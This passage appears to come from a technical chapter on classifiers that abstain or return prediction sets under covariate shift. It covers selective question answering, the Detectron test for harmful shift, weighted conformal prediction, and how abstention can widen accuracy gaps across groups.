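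Some methods estimate density directly, but many use a distance instead, such as that from an input to its nearest training examples in a network's internal features. A low density is hard to interpret by itself. If group A consisted of 1,000 equally common kinds of scan, each kind would have a probability of 0.0009, and a threshold that rejected C would reject all of A too. The density ratio avoids this problem because splitting a group divides P and Q by the same factor, but the ratio is hard to estimate where training data are scarce.

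An unfamiliar input can also be easy to predict correctly. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) leaves distance out of its risk score for this reason. A score that includes distance and is fitted on a few example shifts assigns high risk to inputs far from the reference data. This is correct for some shifts, such as requests with many possible intents, but it overestimates the risk for easy new classes and underestimates it for knowledge questions that resemble the reference data but get confident wrong answers.

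The output of a classifier that separates training from test inputs can easily be converted into a density ratio, but it can wrongly indicate that an input lacks support. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) drew test inputs from a distribution whose density ratio was finite everywhere. In about 2% of cases, a random forest still gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input came from the test sample, which implies an infinite ratio.

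The last signal is disagreement between models that fit the training data about equally well. With one parameter per group, such models can give any probability in D, so their disagreement correctly identifies D as unsupported. The logistic regressions, however, all predict a negative label there. If the true probability of a positive label in D is 0.9, they are all wrong and their agreement is misleading.

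### Selective prediction under shift

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) published an early study of these signals in language processing, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers appear in short Wikipedia passages, then tested it on 8,000 questions that it could decline to answer. Half of these came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, including ones on news articles and trivia.

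When the model's highest probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on the SQuAD half and 45% of the time on the other half. With a single threshold, the model therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions. To fix this, Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a random forest that predicts whether the model's answer is right from the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and a second dataset, used a third dataset for testing, and averaged the results over all 20 pairings of the second and third datasets.

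| Signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, with dropout features | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking of right above wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The dropout features come from running the model 30 times with dropout left on, so they make each answer far more expensive.

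If a perfect detector rejected every question from outside SQuAD, the system would answer 50% of questions at 81% accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on SQuAD. That is slightly better than using the highest probability but worse than the calibrator. Rejecting every unfamiliar input also rejects the questions that the model would have got right, which made up 40% to 50% of most of the other datasets.

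The calibrator had almost no advantage when all test questions came from the same source, because ranking them by highest probability then worked well enough. In one pairing, Kamath and colleagues also examined 100 answers that were marked wrong despite high confidence from the calibrator, and found that 62 were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the expected wording.

Later work on images found that abstention becomes less effective as the shift grows. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted at five levels of severity, and on tissue slides from a hospital system absent from training. It compared each classifier's accuracy at every level of coverage with an oracle bound. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which covers the same experiments, reports that accuracy fell further below this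 bound as the shift intensified, so the inputs that the classifiers accepted were no longer reliably the easy ones.

#### Language models that may decline

Saeed and colleagues tested small language models that choose from a list of options or abstain, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions. They fitted a risk score to the model's probabilities and related signals, using familiar tasks and two example shifts. They then tried thresholds on this score, from strict to permissive, on separate labelled data. A threshold passed if the 90% upper confidence limit on its error rate was below 10%.

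The test sets included new domains, such as banking requests with 77 possible intents and tweets about financial news. Over 27 combinations of test set and random seed, errors exceeded the target as follows:

| Method | Tests above the 10% target, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 3 to 5 |
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 5 to 15 |
| Conformal sets, answering only if one option remains | 9 to 14 |

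If the calibration data had matched the test data, a certified threshold should have failed at most about three times in 27. The learned score came close to this rate, but Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees it under shifts not seen in calibration. Using distance to choose between thresholds made little difference. The results do not isolate covariate shift, because the class frequencies or the list of options also changed in some test sets.

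Agreement between a model's answers may be a better signal than its token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models in some languages and tested them in others. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 with its agreement-based method and 0.14 with token probabilities. However, a variant that combined the two signals did worse than token probabilities alone when the shift was between mathematics datasets.

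A guarantee under covariate shift needs stronger assumptions. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs to certify both coverage and the error rate among answers. Its method assumes a known upper limit on the density ratio, so it does not apply to a population that includes group D. It does not certify a policy that rejects every input.

### A test for harmful covariate shift

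Sometimes the decision is whether to keep using a classifier at all, which depends on a batch of inputs rather than a single one. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) adapted Rejectron into a test for this decision, the Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*.

1. Train a new classifier to match the training labels while contradicting the deployed classifier on as many of the unlabelled test inputs as possible.
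2. Set aside the test inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Train up to five in total.
3. Calculate the share of test inputs on which at least one new classifier disagreed with the deployed one.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with held-out training inputs in place of the test inputs, using samples of the same size.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the test inputs is above the 95th percentile of these 100 results.

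The comparison with held-out inputs is necessary because a flexible classifier can learn to disagree on some inputs even without a shift. Disagreement should be easier to learn where the training data do not determine the labels.

Matching the training labels has priority, as in Rejectron. With N test inputs, each test input counts 1/(N + 1) as much as a training example. Ginsberg and colleagues also stop training if accuracy on held-out training inputs falls by more than 5%.

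A second version of the test averages the classifiers' predictions and compares the entropy of these averages on the two samples. The next table shows the percentage of 100 trials in which each method detected a real shift, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The three figures in each cell are for 10, 20 and 50 test inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue slides from other hospitals | Heart disease records |
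|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Deployed model's output probabilities | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |
| Train-versus-test classifier | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
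| Distance in feature space | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 | 11 / 36 / 66 |

The Detectron could usually detect the shift in the slides from ten examples, but it needed about 50 to detect the subtle shift in the photographs. The train-versus-test classifier and the distance measure detected the shift in the photographs no more often than they would have raised false alarms on unshifted data. An ordinary ensemble rarely disagreed about the slides, because its members were all trained in the same way and their training, unlike the Detectron's, did not encourage them to predict other labels.

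These results don't show how well the test ignores harmless shifts, because the deployed models lost accuracy under all three shifts. The test can also miss a harmful shift if the model class is too simple, as with the logistic regressions in group D, because no model in the class can both fit the training data and disagree. If training goes on too long, the new classifiers learn to disagree on nearly everything in both samples, so comparing the samples no longer reveals a shift.

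Later papers address some of these limits. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks for a method that raises an alarm only if the model gets worse, and notes that tests based on ensemble disagreement may require fine-tuning a large network. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different training loss for problems with more than two classes. With two classes, the new loss is equivalent to the original.

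Running a test repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on 20 independent batches without a shift, has a 64% chance of raising at least one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a sequential test, which controls false alarms while data keep arriving.

### Weighted conformal prediction

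Instead of rejecting an input, a classifier can return a set of possible labels and make the set larger where support is poor. Conformal prediction does this with a held-out calibration sample. Each calibration example gets a score that is high if its label was surprising, for instance 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to that label. To build a set with 80% coverage for a new input, the method finds a cutoff near the 80th percentile of these scores and includes every label whose score is no higher. The true label then falls in the set at least 80% of the time, provided the calibration and test data come from the same distribution. (Coverage here means how often the set contains the true label.)

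Under covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues weight the scores by the density ratio. For a new input x and calibration inputs x₁ to x_n, the score of calibration example i has weight

w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)).

The new input's true score is unknown, so its share of the total weight, w(x) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)), is placed on a score of infinity. If this share exceeds the permitted miss rate, the cutoff is infinite and the prediction set includes every label.

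#### One large weight

Suppose a classifier, fitted on separate data, gives the true probabilities in A, B and C. With 100 calibration examples, we expect 90 from A, nine from B and one from C. Their weights add up to 10 + 40 + 40 = 90. A new input from C has a weight of 40, so its share of the total weight is 40/130, or 31%. That is more than the permitted 20%, so its prediction set contains both labels, even though the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.8.

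| Group | Ordinary set, 1,000 examples | Own share, 100 examples | Weighted set, 100 examples | Own share, 1,000 examples | Weighted set, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.1% | positive | 0.01% | positive |
| B | empty | 4.7% | both | 0.5% | both |
| C | empty | 31% | both | 4.3% | negative |

The ordinary sets contain the true label 81% of the time in training but only 10% on test inputs from groups A to C. Labels in A are usually unsurprising, and most of the calibration sample comes from A, so the cutoff is too strict for the other groups. With weights and 1,000 examples, the sets contain the true label 90% of the time on the test inputs.

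An experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues shows a milder version of the same effect. They predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements, artificially shifted the test data, and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of shifted test points on average. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the exact ratio and 91.0% with estimated ratios. Weighting made coverage vary more between splits because it reduced the effective sample size.

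#### What the guarantee covers

The 80% guarantee holds on average over calibration samples and test inputs, so coverage can be lower for a particular patient, group or calibration sample. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical labels, guaranteeing coverage at almost every input for every distribution would require intervals of infinite expected length.

Conformal prediction also sets no limit on the error rate among confident answers. Suppose a method with an 80% coverage target returns both labels for half of all inputs. Those sets always contain the true label, so the method can miss on 40% of the other inputs and still meet its target. This, along with the shift itself, helps explain why answering only when the conformal set had a single label did badly in Saeed and colleagues' experiment.

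Prediction sets are also not guaranteed to be useful. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* points out that very wide intervals cannot inform a decision, and that the system then needs a way to abstain.

The guarantee requires P to be positive wherever Q is, and it requires the correct ratio. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the ratio must be known exactly or approximated well. If a user knew that D had no support, giving it infinite weight would produce the correct set, which contains both labels. But an estimator usually returns a finite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues kept the random forest's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical problems, which limits the estimated ratio to 99. With 1,000 calibration examples, a weight of 99 gives D only about 10% of the total weight. The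 set for D can then contain a single label, chosen by a model that has no data on D.

### Unequal rejection across groups of people

Average coverage and accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low, on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more, but on the CelebA hair-colour task it fell for the group that started with the lowest accuracy. On a dataset of sentence pairs, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

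In one medical example, a classifier meant to detect fluid around the lung can learn to look for a chest tube, because patients with the condition often have one. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones still waiting for treatment.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. Suppose margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 1 in one group and −0.5 in another, and the classifier answers only if its confidence is at least 1.

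| Mean margin | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage with abstention | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

The second group gets fewer answers, and a larger share of them are wrong. For a broad family of symmetric distributions, Jones and colleagues prove that abstaining more raises accuracy if accuracy starts above one half and lowers it if accuracy starts below. This can happen without any shift between training and test, but a shift towards the second group would make it affect more people.

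Even with better signals of support, a model may correctly reject inputs from a group with little training data and still serve that group badly. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on light-skinned celebrities received images of people who were not light-skinned. That alarm is appropriate, but if a similar alarm stops a hospital from using a model, patients there may receive worse care than patients elsewhere.

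One response is to set separate thresholds for different groups of inputs, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) does for exam questions grouped by topic and estimated difficulty. When the mix of groups shifted, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. On a harder benchmark, these models either abstained on every question or still exceeded the limit.

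Separate thresholds also need labelled data from each group. If a classifier is right on all ten labelled examples from a group, the upper limit on its error rate at 90% confidence is still 21%. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes at least 22 examples without a mistake. Salem and colleagues require 30 examples before a group gets its own threshold, and smaller groups use the threshold of a larger one, so the rarest groups get the least protection.

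Another approach is to make the classifier's accuracy more equal across groups before it abstains. When Jones and colleagues trained models with Group DRO, abstention improved accuracy in the worst group on every dataset. Group DRO requires group labels during training and cannot help a group missing from the training data.

For such a group, the remedy is to collect data. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that abstention will protect under-represented people from harmful mistakes, but warn that it gives designers an alternative to collecting representative data. Kalai and Kanade say abstention should not become an excuse for failing to collect such data, and add that passing rejected cases to a person could reveal someone's identity. In the running example, labelling 1,000 test inputs would include about 100 from group D, enough to estimate the probability of a positive label there to within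 about 0.1.
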